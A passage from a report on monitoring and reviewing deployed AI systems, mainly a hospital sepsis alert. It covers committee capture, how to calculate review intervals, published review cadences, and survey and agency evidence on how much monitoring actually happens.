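Another danger is that none of the nine members feels responsible for a decision they share. Each can assume that another member has checked the figures. OpenAI's framework avoids part of this problem because the group only advises, and one person makes the decision and accepts the risk. The chair of the hospital's committee could similarly sign each decision. A signature shows who must answer for the decision, but it doesn't make the other eight members read the report, so the chair could also ask a different member each time to open the discussion by naming the report's weakest point.

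Many members will also lack technical expertise. They need to know what follows if the calibration slope falls, which the validator can explain in a sentence, but they don't need to calculate it. They can also ask for outside help. OpenAI, for example, allows its Safety Advisory Group to obtain independent opinions from experts in the relevant field, such as biology, who need not be experts in AI. But if only the validator understands the figures, the validator effectively makes the decision, so at least two members should know enough to question the validator's methods. The hospital may have to train or recruit them.

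The alert's owner can restrict or stop it without waiting for the next committee meeting. Software can act even faster. In Joseph's design, a breach of a safety metric triggers an automatic return to an earlier version or to silent running, and the people responsible get a message.

OpenAI has a fast track for urgent risks, and its leaders can make decisions without waiting for advice from the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster". This is sensible when they want to stop a model, but it also lets them release one without the group's advice, and a mistaken release is much more dangerous than a delayed one. A better rule would let leaders bypass the group only to make a system safer.

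The hardest problem is capture, in which the people who profit from a system come to control its review. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and decides whether to reappoint members after their one-year terms. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the members as internal safety leaders, so they review their own employer's products. The framework also asks them to keep their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must then acknowledge this publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, when a competitor is already selling a similar product.

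The leadership also controls the staff who prepare the evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Because leadership could disband such a team, a committee's independence depends on who controls these staff as well as on who its members are.

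OpenAI's framework provides some protection against capture. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations. The hospital could go further by having its board appoint committee members for fixed terms and giving the validator a right to speak to the board without executives present. Rules on outside work would also help. OpenAI's protocols for its new outside assessors include cooling-off periods, and the hospital could make committee members wait a year before taking a job with the alert's provider.

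## How often to review

The invented hospital's governance committee meets every three months, but the sepsis alert can develop a fault on any day. If the alert's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%, it will miss 50 more patients a month. If nobody notices until the next meeting, it will miss about 75 extra patients on average and 150 at worst. The two-week wait for outcome labels adds another 25 to both figures.

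The hospital needs continuous automatic checks, statistical checks on longer periods, and a committee that meets a few times a year but can also meet at short notice. Weekly committee meetings would not solve the problem, because a week of data often can't show whether sensitivity has fallen.

### Calculating the interval

How often a committee should review a system depends on how fast a fault harms people, how fast the system can change, how long outcomes take to appear, and how many cases are needed to measure performance reliably.

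The speed of harm and the wait for outcomes limit how long the hospital can leave between readings:

longest interval = (acceptable harm from one fault ÷ harm per month) − wait for outcomes − time to respond

Suppose the hospital will accept at most 80 extra missed cases from any one fault, about eight of which would lead to serious harm. At 50 extra missed cases a month, it has 1.6 months to find and contain the fault. The labels take half a month and the response takes three days, or 0.1 months, which leaves one month between readings.

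The number of cases limits how short the interval can be. To detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁, the hospital needs about

n = (1.96 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 1.645 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

cases. With that many, a test at the 5% level that looks for a change in either direction will detect the fall 95% of the time. For a fall from 60% to 50%, n is about 318, which the hospital collects in 19 days. One week's 115 cases would reveal the fall only about six times in ten, while a month's 500 nearly always would. Monthly readings therefore satisfy both limits.

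A hospital with 50 sepsis cases a month may have no workable review interval. If it accepts a tenth as much harm, it must still review at least monthly, but it needs more than six months to collect 318 cases. It therefore depends on record reviews and pooled data.

By the time either hospital has the 318 cases needed to detect a ten-point fall, the alert has missed about 32 extra patients (10% of 318). A five-point fall takes about 1,265 cases to detect, and by then the alert has missed 63 extra patients. The smaller decline harms more people before it can be detected from outcomes, which is a good reason to monitor inputs and read records as well as count outcomes.

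How quickly a problem can develop determines whether the hospital has to check for it daily. A provider's update or a renamed laboratory test can damage the alert overnight, so the hospital counts missing inputs every day. Slow drift, such as the decline in calibration that Kopanitsa observed over several months, would barely show from one day to the next.

A low error calculated before the outcomes are complete can be falsely reassuring. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for software that forecasts drug sales, therefore measures performance only once the sales figures are final. But even a short wait matters if the system changes quickly. In the simulation reported in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, labels that came a week late made the alarms lag several steps behind the drift.

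The same reasoning gives very different schedules for other systems. The bank's figures here are invented too.

| System | Harm from a fault | Wait for outcomes | Data for a reliable reading | Suitable interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert, 500 cases a month | 50 more missed cases a month | 2 weeks | 318 cases, or 19 days | Inputs daily, sensitivity monthly |
| Sepsis alert, 50 cases a month | 5 more missed cases a month | 2 weeks | 318 cases, or 6 months | Inputs daily, records monthly, sensitivity twice a year |
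| Credit model, 2,000 loans a month, defaults rising from 5% to 6% | 20 more defaults a month | 12 months | 6,700 loans, or over 3 months | Applicants and early missed payments monthly, defaults quarterly |
| Agent that makes payments | Immediate loss | None, if the logs are complete | One forbidden payment | Before every payment |

The credit model would produce 240 extra defaults before the first affected loans had run for 12 months. More frequent meetings cannot shorten that wait, so the bank needs a proxy outcome, such as a missed payment in the first three months.

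### Looking often without reacting to chance

A team can check a figure weekly without basing it on only one week's data. If the hospital recalculates sensitivity every Monday for the latest four weeks with complete labels, each figure covers about 460 cases. After three weeks of data at 50%, the rolling figure will be about 52.5%, below the 54% that triggers a review. A calendar-month figure could take longer to show the same fault, because a fall in the middle of March would lower March's figure only to 55%.

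The drawback is more false alarms. With the 54% trigger and normal sensitivity, the rolling figure could cause one as often as about every four years, compared with every 27 years for the monthly figure. That is tolerable for one metric, but a team with many metrics should use a method designed for repeated checks. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes an "anytime-valid" method for credit-risk models, meaning its limit on false alarms holds however often the bank checks.

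A figure can also cover too long a period. If the alert works normally for three years and its sensitivity then falls to 50% for a month, its sensitivity since launch is still 59.7%. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) deals with this by restarting its totals each month or quarter. The test sorts patients into fixed risk groups, adds each new patient to the totals for one group, and compares the observed cases with the expected ones. In simulations, it detected a model whose predictions were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.8, in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. The false-alarm rate was about 5%, but that applies to a single test at a fixed point. A team that repeated the test after every patient and stopped at the first alarm would have a much higher false-alarm rate.

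The test takes about 1.5 milliseconds to run. Frequent checks are expensive mainly because people have to investigate the alarms.

### A calendar with five layers

The hospital could organise its reviews like this:

| Layer | Purpose | Who takes part | Output | Basis of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Catch sudden faults, such as missing inputs, late scores, a failed filter or a forbidden action by an agent | Software, with a person on call | An alarm or an automatic block | Calculation |
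| Weekly | Look through overrides, complaints, near misses and support tickets | Owner, data scientist, senior nurse | A list of records to read and faults to escalate | Convention |
| Monthly | Judge sensitivity and calibration, and test some of the controls | Technical review group, owner, validator | Checked figures, with an action for every breach | Calculation |
| Quarterly | Compare risks across systems and follow up overdue repairs | Governance committee | A recorded decision on each system | Convention |
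| Yearly | Decide whether the hospital still needs the system, and whether the monitoring works | Validator, internal audit, patient representatives, committee, board | A renewed approval with an end date | Convention, or a rule in some sectors |

**Continuous checks**

A daily count of missing inputs is frequent enough for the sepsis alert, because noticing a problem a day late would mean fewer than two extra missed cases. Payments made by an AI agent need to be checked one by one, before each is sent. Some continuous checks can also help the person using the system. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how uncertain a radiology model is about each scan for a brain bleed. The radiologist gets a warning while reading the scan, and the hospital can follow the model's performance in real time.

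**Weekly.** The weekly meeting is for problems that don't yet show in the statistics. Sensitivity will be low by chance in about one week a year, so a single low week justifies reading some records but not changing the alert. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, reviews an AI deployment weekly, according to *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*. For software that writes clinical notes, the weekly work can include grading a sample. Shah and colleagues argue that quality checks can't be left to later audits and user complaints alone. Grading 50 notes a week at 18 minutes each takes 15 hours, and after four weeks the hospital has the 200 notes it needs for a usable error rate.

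The main statistical review of the sepsis alert is monthly, and the calculation above supports this interval. Figures for small groups of patients still cover a rolling 12 months.

Quarterly committee meetings are acceptable only because the owner, acting alone, can restrict the alert and the chair can call the members together within days. A committee with no procedure for urgent meetings would need to meet much more often. The calculation does not require a three-month interval.

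**Yearly.** Some organisations must review their systems every year. New York City employers, for example, need an annual bias audit for certain hiring tools. In hospitals, yearly review seems to have begun partly as a stopgap. A chief medical informatics officer interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, so the early advice was to "just check it once a year at least for right now". The officer added that monitoring now needs to be more nuanced.

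Annual review is still sensible for questions that change slowly. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) separates routine performance monitoring from a regular "health check", a comprehensive review that the system's owner has to arrange. It covers the monitoring practices and the health check procedure itself. Reviewing the monitoring practices matters because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, baselines, thresholds and alarm rules can stop representing acceptable behaviour when models, data or policies change.

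Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds and baselines more often, for example every month or quarter, and recording each decision. This is risky if the hospital treats thresholds and baselines alike. If it resets "normal" sensitivity to the latest result each quarter, the baseline can fall a little at a time, as it did for AEGIS's brain-tumour model. The technical group can update seasonal baselines every quarter, but the 50% limit on tolerable harm should change only if the committee decides to accept a different amount of harm.

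Because the yearly approval expires, somebody has to make a case for keeping the system. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses for systems that change and whose performance nobody can monitor. Such a system would get a short licence and then have to pass validation again. The small hospital could do the same with an alert whose performance it can't measure reliably.

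### Events that force an early review

The calendar covers only periods in which nothing important happens. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's regulator of banks and insurers, lists events that should prompt a review, including changes to a model or its supporting components, breaches of performance limits, and significant changes in the data. Altered data definitions count, so the renamed lactate test would have qualified. The hospital's list could be:

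| Event | First step | What the review must settle |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model, or the hospital changes its settings | Run the fixed test set, before the change goes live if possible | Whether the earlier results still apply |
| A new group of patients or a new use | Score the new group silently | Whether the system is accurate enough for them |
| A serious incident | Contain the fault the same day | Who else the fault affected, and whether the law requires a report |
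| A breached threshold | Follow the escalation table | Whether to continue, restrict or stop |
| A failed control test | Switch to the backup control, or restrict the system | How long the control had been failing, and what got past it |

The scope of a review should depend on the event that prompted it. An upgrade that changes only the colour of the alert on a nurse's screen may need a short test with nurses, but it doesn't require recalculating the system's sensitivity.

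Generative systems have more parts that can change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists the model, its instructions, its tools and the templates of the patient records it reads. If another model grades the outputs, that grader can change too, such as when staff revise its rubric or its developer updates it. A fall in the average grade might mean worse outputs or a stricter grader. To see whether the grader has changed, the paper recommends regrading a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. Clinicians should also review new cases, because the fixed set can't show whether the grader is reliable on current patients. If the grader blocks outputs before they reach staff, the clinicians' sample should include both blocked and accepted outputs.

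Each event needs someone to report it. A laboratory manager who renames a test may not know that an AI system uses the result. The hospital could add a question to its form for IT and laboratory changes about which AI systems use the affected data, and send the answer to the owners of those systems.

Frequent updates can make outcome monitoring nearly useless. After a new version goes live, the hospital needs 19 days to collect 318 cases and another two weeks for the last labels, or 33 days in all. If the provider updates the model every four weeks, each version will be replaced before the hospital has a reliable figure for it. The hospital can ask for fewer updates or rely more on tests before each one. It can also pool results across versions, but the pooled figure may then look acceptable even if one version performs badly.

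### When to change the interval

The hospital should review a system more often after a launch or a major update, when a result is close to a threshold, or when more people start to depend on it. For the first three months of a new alert, for instance, the committee could meet monthly and the owner could read every missed case that staff report.

More patients can sharply reduce the time allowed between reviews. If the number of sepsis cases doubled and the hospital still accepted at most 80 extra missed cases, the longest interval would fall from a month to about six days, because the wait for labels and the response time would stay the same. Collecting 318 cases would still take nine or ten days, which is longer than that interval. Reviewing more often would not solve this, so the hospital would have to get its labels sooner or find the fault by other means.

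The committee can lengthen an interval after a long stable period, but only for the same version, used on similar patients, with controls that have passed their tests. Even then, it should calculate the possible harm from waiting longer. If the hospital measured sensitivity quarterly instead of monthly, the worst case would rise from about 75 extra missed cases to 175, including those missed while waiting for labels. That is hard to justify for a sepsis alert, though it may be fine for a model that predicts missed appointments. Some checks should stay frequent even if nothing has changed. Helsedirektoratet says regular security testing is essential even for an unchanged system, because people may discover new vulnerabilities or somebody may have altered it without permission.

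Reviewing too often also causes problems. If each of the committee's nine members spends an hour reading and two hours in each meeting, quarterly meetings take 108 hours a year and weekly ones take 1,404. Most of the additional meetings would discuss figures that had changed only by chance. Members might start to skim the papers, and staff might change the alert in response to noise. If staff moved the alert's threshold every week to cancel the previous week's deviation, the typical weekly swing in sensitivity would grow by about 40%.

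Reviews also take staff time. *Hidden labor* warns that if hospitals treat monitoring as general IT overhead, they may not notice whether staff can do the extra work without neglecting other services. IHI's *AI Monitoring* recommends more frequent reviews for higher-risk tools. A hospital that lacks the staff time to review every system on the full schedule should therefore cut reviews of its scheduling software before the monthly check of its sepsis alert.

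### What hospitals, banks and public bodies publish

Published advice for hospitals tends to specify how often to review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* uses weekly or monthly reviews in its hospital example, and earlier reviews after incidents, sudden shifts in performance or updates. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (2026), written for small and medium-sized companies in medical AI, combines automatic checks with monthly or quarterly meetings of data scientists, clinicians and ethics experts.

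That framework suggests, as an example, an alarm when accuracy differs by more than 10% between groups. If the hospital applied a limit of 10 percentage points to monthly sensitivity, a group with 50 sepsis cases a month would exceed it by chance about one month in six. The meeting schedule is reasonable, but the alarm needs data from a longer period.

Bank regulators have moved towards letting risk determine the review interval. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance dropped the annual review. Banks may still choose to keep it for their most material models, including those that depend heavily on market assumptions, according to a summary by the consultancy Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

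The U.S. Office of Management and Budget's memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required the larger agencies' AI governance boards to meet at least twice a year. The government has since replaced that memo. Canada's directive on automated decisions, quoted in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), requires agencies to monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis" and lets them set the schedule.

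| Published cadence | Applies to | Routine interval |
|---|---|---|
| UW Health's practice | One US health system | Weekly |
| *Keeping an Eye on AI* | Hospital example | Weekly or monthly |
| *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* | Smaller medical AI companies | Monthly or quarterly meetings |
| US bank guidance, 2011 to 2026 | Banks | At least yearly |
| Federal Reserve, since April 2026 | Banks | Depends on the model |
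| OSFI, from May 2027 | Canadian financial institutions | Depends on the model's risk rating |
| M-24-10, replaced in 2025 | Larger US federal agencies | Board at least twice a year; list of AI uses at least yearly |
| Canada's directive | Federal agencies | "On a scheduled basis" |

These intervals describe different activities, so they conflict less than they seem to. An organisation can check a dashboard weekly and also hold a board meeting twice a year. If it copied only one row, it would leave a gap. For example, its board might meet twice a year while nobody read the monthly figures.

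OSFI's approach is the most useful example for a regulator that doesn't want to prescribe a review interval. Institutions rate each model's risk, and the rating determines how often they monitor and review the model. The rating can take account of effects on customers as well as portfolio size. For every model whose risk is more than negligible, the inventory must show the dates of the last and next reviews, so an auditor can count the overdue ones. The inventory doesn't have to show why the institution chose the interval, but adding the four quantities to each entry would let an auditor challenge that choice as well as any delay.

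## How organisations monitor and review in practice

Published schedules describe what organisations should do, but evidence of what they actually do comes mainly from questionnaires, public inventories and the papers that manufacturers send to regulators. These sources are much better for establishing whether a check exists than whether it works.

### US hospitals in 2024

The American Hospital Association, a trade body, surveys US hospitals about their IT. In its 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their patient-record software, up from 66% a year earlier. Those hospitals also reported how many of their models they had evaluated on their own data:

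| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Any models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the hospitals that used predictive AI, and rounding explains why 58% and 20% make 79%.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 studies, reports that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their models after launch in 2024, a much lower figure. It cites *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the same survey. The 58.1% matches the "all or most models" column, as do that paper's figures for accuracy and bias, but both the paper's sentence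 on monitoring and the review omit the words "all or most". So 79% of hospitals using predictive AI monitored at least a few of their models, and 58% monitored all or most of them.

The review also states that most of the 58.1% lacked continuous drift detection, but Huang and colleagues do not report this, and the survey had no questions about drift.

The 58% figure is more useful to a patient, who depends on one particular model, because a hospital that runs 50 models and checks three counts towards the 79%. The 58% may still overstate monitoring, because the question combined it with evaluation. A hospital that checked each model once, a month after launch, could give the same answer as one that checks every day.

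The "don't know" answers are at least as worrying. 79% monitored something and 18% didn't know, which leaves only about 3% who said they monitored nothing. The person answering is usually the chief information officer or whoever knows most about the hospital's IT. Somebody else at the hospital may be monitoring the models, but the results evidently aren't reaching the person who answered.

Only about half of hospitals replied, and they reported on themselves. Huang and colleagues found that non-responding hospitals were more often small, rural and independent. Analysts gave more weight to responding hospitals that resembled them, but this cannot correct for unmeasured differences. If half of AI-using hospitals did not reply, and only 40% of those monitored most of their models, the true figure would be 49%, not 58%.

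Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%, while the share that tested any of them rose only from 73% to 74%. Hospitals that already did some testing probably extended it to more models, and few other hospitals started testing.

Among surveyed hospitals using predictive AI, 66% said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, 60% named department leaders and 55% named a senior executive. Hospitals could choose several answers, and 74% did, so the survey does not show how many had a single accountable owner for each model.

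### Where the 9% comes from

Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a surveillance plan. The figure comes from a review of FDA summary documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of these documents, 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale.

A prospective study, which collects data on new patients as they are treated, is a demanding form of surveillance. A manufacturer could plan to analyse complaints and returned data without running one, so some of the other 630 devices may still have had a surveillance plan.

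The documents are also incomplete. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that many summaries lacked basic information, such as the design of the study behind the clearance. Only 6.1% reported safety risks. If a summary omits even the study design, the lack of any mention of surveillance is weak evidence that none takes place.

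The 9% therefore measures what manufacturers disclose in public documents. It is compatible with the 79%, which is about hospitals, because a hospital could monitor a device even if the manufacturer has published no surveillance study. But the hospital would not know what other customers had found.

### US federal agencies at the April 2026 deadline

By 3 April 2026, US agencies had to apply the minimum practices in OMB's memo to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes 15 agencies by name. It does not give totals for all 28, so the results cannot be turned into a compliance rate. Some agencies belong in more than one row:

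| Result | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Said they had complied | Labor (one high-impact system), Veterans Affairs (90 in use), NASA (one) |
| Had met only some requirements | State, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Moved systems out of the high-impact category | Energy (two), EPA (one) |
| Retired systems or took them out of use | Veterans Affairs (four), State (one) |
| Had identified no high-impact systems | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
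| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Neither replied nor published an updated inventory | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed monitoring protocols as still in development and the independent review as not completed.

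Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do and filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 systems, which include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. But some entries may be wrong. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that the department's AI inventory contained missing or incorrect information. As of September 2025, the department had still not carried out the recommendation to correct it, according to *Veterans Affairs*, GAO testimony to Congress (Harris, 2025). It may have done so since, but someone outside the department should check a sample of the 90 entries against the test results.

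**Reclassified systems.** An agency can meet the deadline by reclassifying systems that don't comply. Suppose it has ten high-impact systems, of which six comply. If it reclassifies three of the others and retires the fourth, it can report 100% compliance without improving the monitoring of any system. Retiring a system does remove a risk, but the three reclassified systems are as risky as before, and the agency no longer has a duty to manage those risks.

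Some reclassifications are reasonable. One of the two Department of Energy systems was Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, and the EPA's was a records management tool. Neither sounds like a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or safety, though that depends on what staff use them for. An agency that reclassifies a system should publish its reason, so that outsiders can tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding an obligation.

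Later evidence gives more cause for concern. The Department of Health and Human Services once listed four systems as needing extra risk management, but FedScoop found that none of them appears as high-impact in its newer inventory. FedScoop also reported that the Department of Homeland Security often used the procedure to exempt systems that the rules presume to be high-impact. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact systems in April. Five months later, its inspector general said that it needed a governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency may therefore have reported none because it hadn't looked properly.

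Interpretation may narrow the category further. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management thinks AI that helps evaluate job applicants is unlikely to need the additional scrutiny. Whether that is right depends on how much the AI's output influences the hiring decision.

Waivers, by contrast, are rare. No agency reported approving one in the compliance plans published in 2025. By April 2026 the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. An agency that wanted to avoid the minimum practices would find it easier to reclassify a system, because a system no longer classed as high-impact is exempt from all of them at once.

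**Missing and late reports.** Before the deadline, MeriTalk, another government technology news site, reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment and that continuous monitoring was still in progress. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, had published no update when FedScoop later checked.

The Department of Homeland Security posted its updated inventory more than three months late, according to FedScoop. The department's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers had been using since May 2025 to photograph people and check their identity against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, which explains some of the delay. But agencies had a year's notice, and the previous administration had introduced many of the same requirements in March 2024.

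Whether an agency publishes its AI inventory on time is not proof of whether it monitors its systems. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), for example, describes a Department of Transportation committee that reviews effects on safety and rights and reports to the department's AI Governance Board, as well as a dedicated database of risk decisions. As described, this was one of the more thorough arrangements, but six months later the department was among those with no updated public inventory, so outsiders could not see what the committee had decided.

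### Whether review changes outcomes

Evidence on banks has the same limitation. The 2024 review by Singapore's financial regulator describes how selected banks validate their higher-risk AI, but does not report how many faulty models the validators stopped.

A committee can prevent harm only if monitoring finds the fault, the finding reaches the committee, the members make a good decision, staff carry it out, and the repair works. If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of faults are corrected. A hospital can therefore truthfully report that it has monitoring and a committee even if most of its faults go uncorrected.

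Studies of AI in hospitals rarely test this chain. Of the 22 studies that Conteh and colleagues reviewed, the only randomised trial tested a sepsis prediction algorithm, and in-hospital deaths fell from 21.3% to 9.0%. The trial did not compare hospitals that monitored an algorithm with hospitals that did not.

Another study in the review followed 70 quality indicators from 2022 to 2025. Hospitals using AI had better trends for pneumonia deaths, but worse trends for readmissions and compliance with sepsis treatment standards. This was an observational study of AI use, so it can't show what caused these trends or what oversight contributed.

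The evidence is better for the first step, finding the fault. One of the reviewed studies tracked software that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The software's AUROC was above 0.95 on public datasets but only about 0.70 in live use, where it varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks. Whether measuring this helped patients depends on what the hospitals then did with the software.

National safety data cannot fill the gap. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices had reports of adverse events after launch and 5.8% had been recalled, lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. Either the AI devices are safer or people are worse at recognising the harm they cause. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found that a lot of data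 was missing and much of the rest was inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports also leave out the most significant risks, such as training data that does not represent the patients a model is used on. Comparing well-monitored devices with neglected ones in this database would mostly measure differences in reporting habits.

A simple comparison of hospitals with and without committees would mislead too. Hospitals with more money can afford both a committee and better care, which would make committees look effective even if they did nothing. Better monitoring also uncovers more incidents, which would make committees look harmful.

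A fairer test would have hospitals introduce the same monitoring and review process in random order. Detecting a change in deaths or serious injuries would take a very large study. If the process cut serious harm from 10 to 9 cases per 10,000 admissions, researchers would need about 1.5 million admissions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

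Time to repair is much easier to study. If review halved the typical time from the start of a fault to a working repair, about 65 faults in total could be enough to show it with the same certainty. Researchers could plant harmless faults in a test copy of each system, so that they knew exactly when each one began and didn't have to rely on incident reports. Repair time is only a proxy for injuries, but it is close enough to be worth measuring, and a hospital group or regulator could run such a study within a year or two.

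### What gets in the way

Monitoring competes for staff with everything else an organisation does. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" (Will, 2026). If an agency loses its reviewers but keeps using the AI, it loses a safeguard even though the software hasn't changed.

Veterans Affairs recorded 229 AI uses in 2024, up from 40 in 2023. In its 2026 budget request, the department then proposed 931 fewer full-time IT posts, attributing the reduction partly to automation. Harris adds that the department had trouble hiring experts in generative AI because private companies want them too.

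**Data and outcome labels.** Problems with data and IT infrastructure were among the most common obstacles to using AI that agencies reported in their 2025 plans, and several agencies repeated the previous year's complaints almost word for word. Poor data hamper monitoring at least as much, because somebody has to link each output to what happened afterwards. With a face-matching app, for example, somebody must establish who the person really was. If officers wrongly fail to match somebody and let them go, the department may never find out.

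**Access to the vendor.** In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their patient-record software. These hospitals depend on that company to tell them when a model changes. Huang and colleagues also found that 16.8% of hospitals were unsure who had developed their models, up from 1.0% the year before. Hospitals that don't know who developed a model can't ask the developer about changes to it.

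**Size and independence.** The survey shows large differences between types of hospital. Apart from the first column of figures, the percentages are shares of AI-using hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models:

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
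| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Customer of the leading record-software vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Belonging to a hospital system seems to matter more than size. The gap in monitoring after launch is 24 percentage points between system and independent hospitals, and 12 between the largest and smallest. This makes sense because a small hospital in a system can use the system's data scientists, while an independent one has to find its own. However, these comparisons are not adjusted for other factors, and the groups overlap. One central office may also have answered for many hospitals in the same system, so the figures could partly reflect the views of a few well-informed people.

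Unmonitored AI is also a problem in hospitals that belong to systems. About 33% of all system hospitals use predictive models without reporting that they monitor most of them, compared with about 23% of all independent hospitals. The share is lower among independent hospitals because they use much less AI.

That could change as adoption spreads. Huang and colleagues recommend that governments and software vendors give small and rural hospitals money and technical help to adopt AI. If this support covers only installation, more hospitals will have predictive AI that they don't check. A grant could instead pay for a monitoring service shared by several independent hospitals, which together would have enough sepsis cases to notice when an alert stops working.
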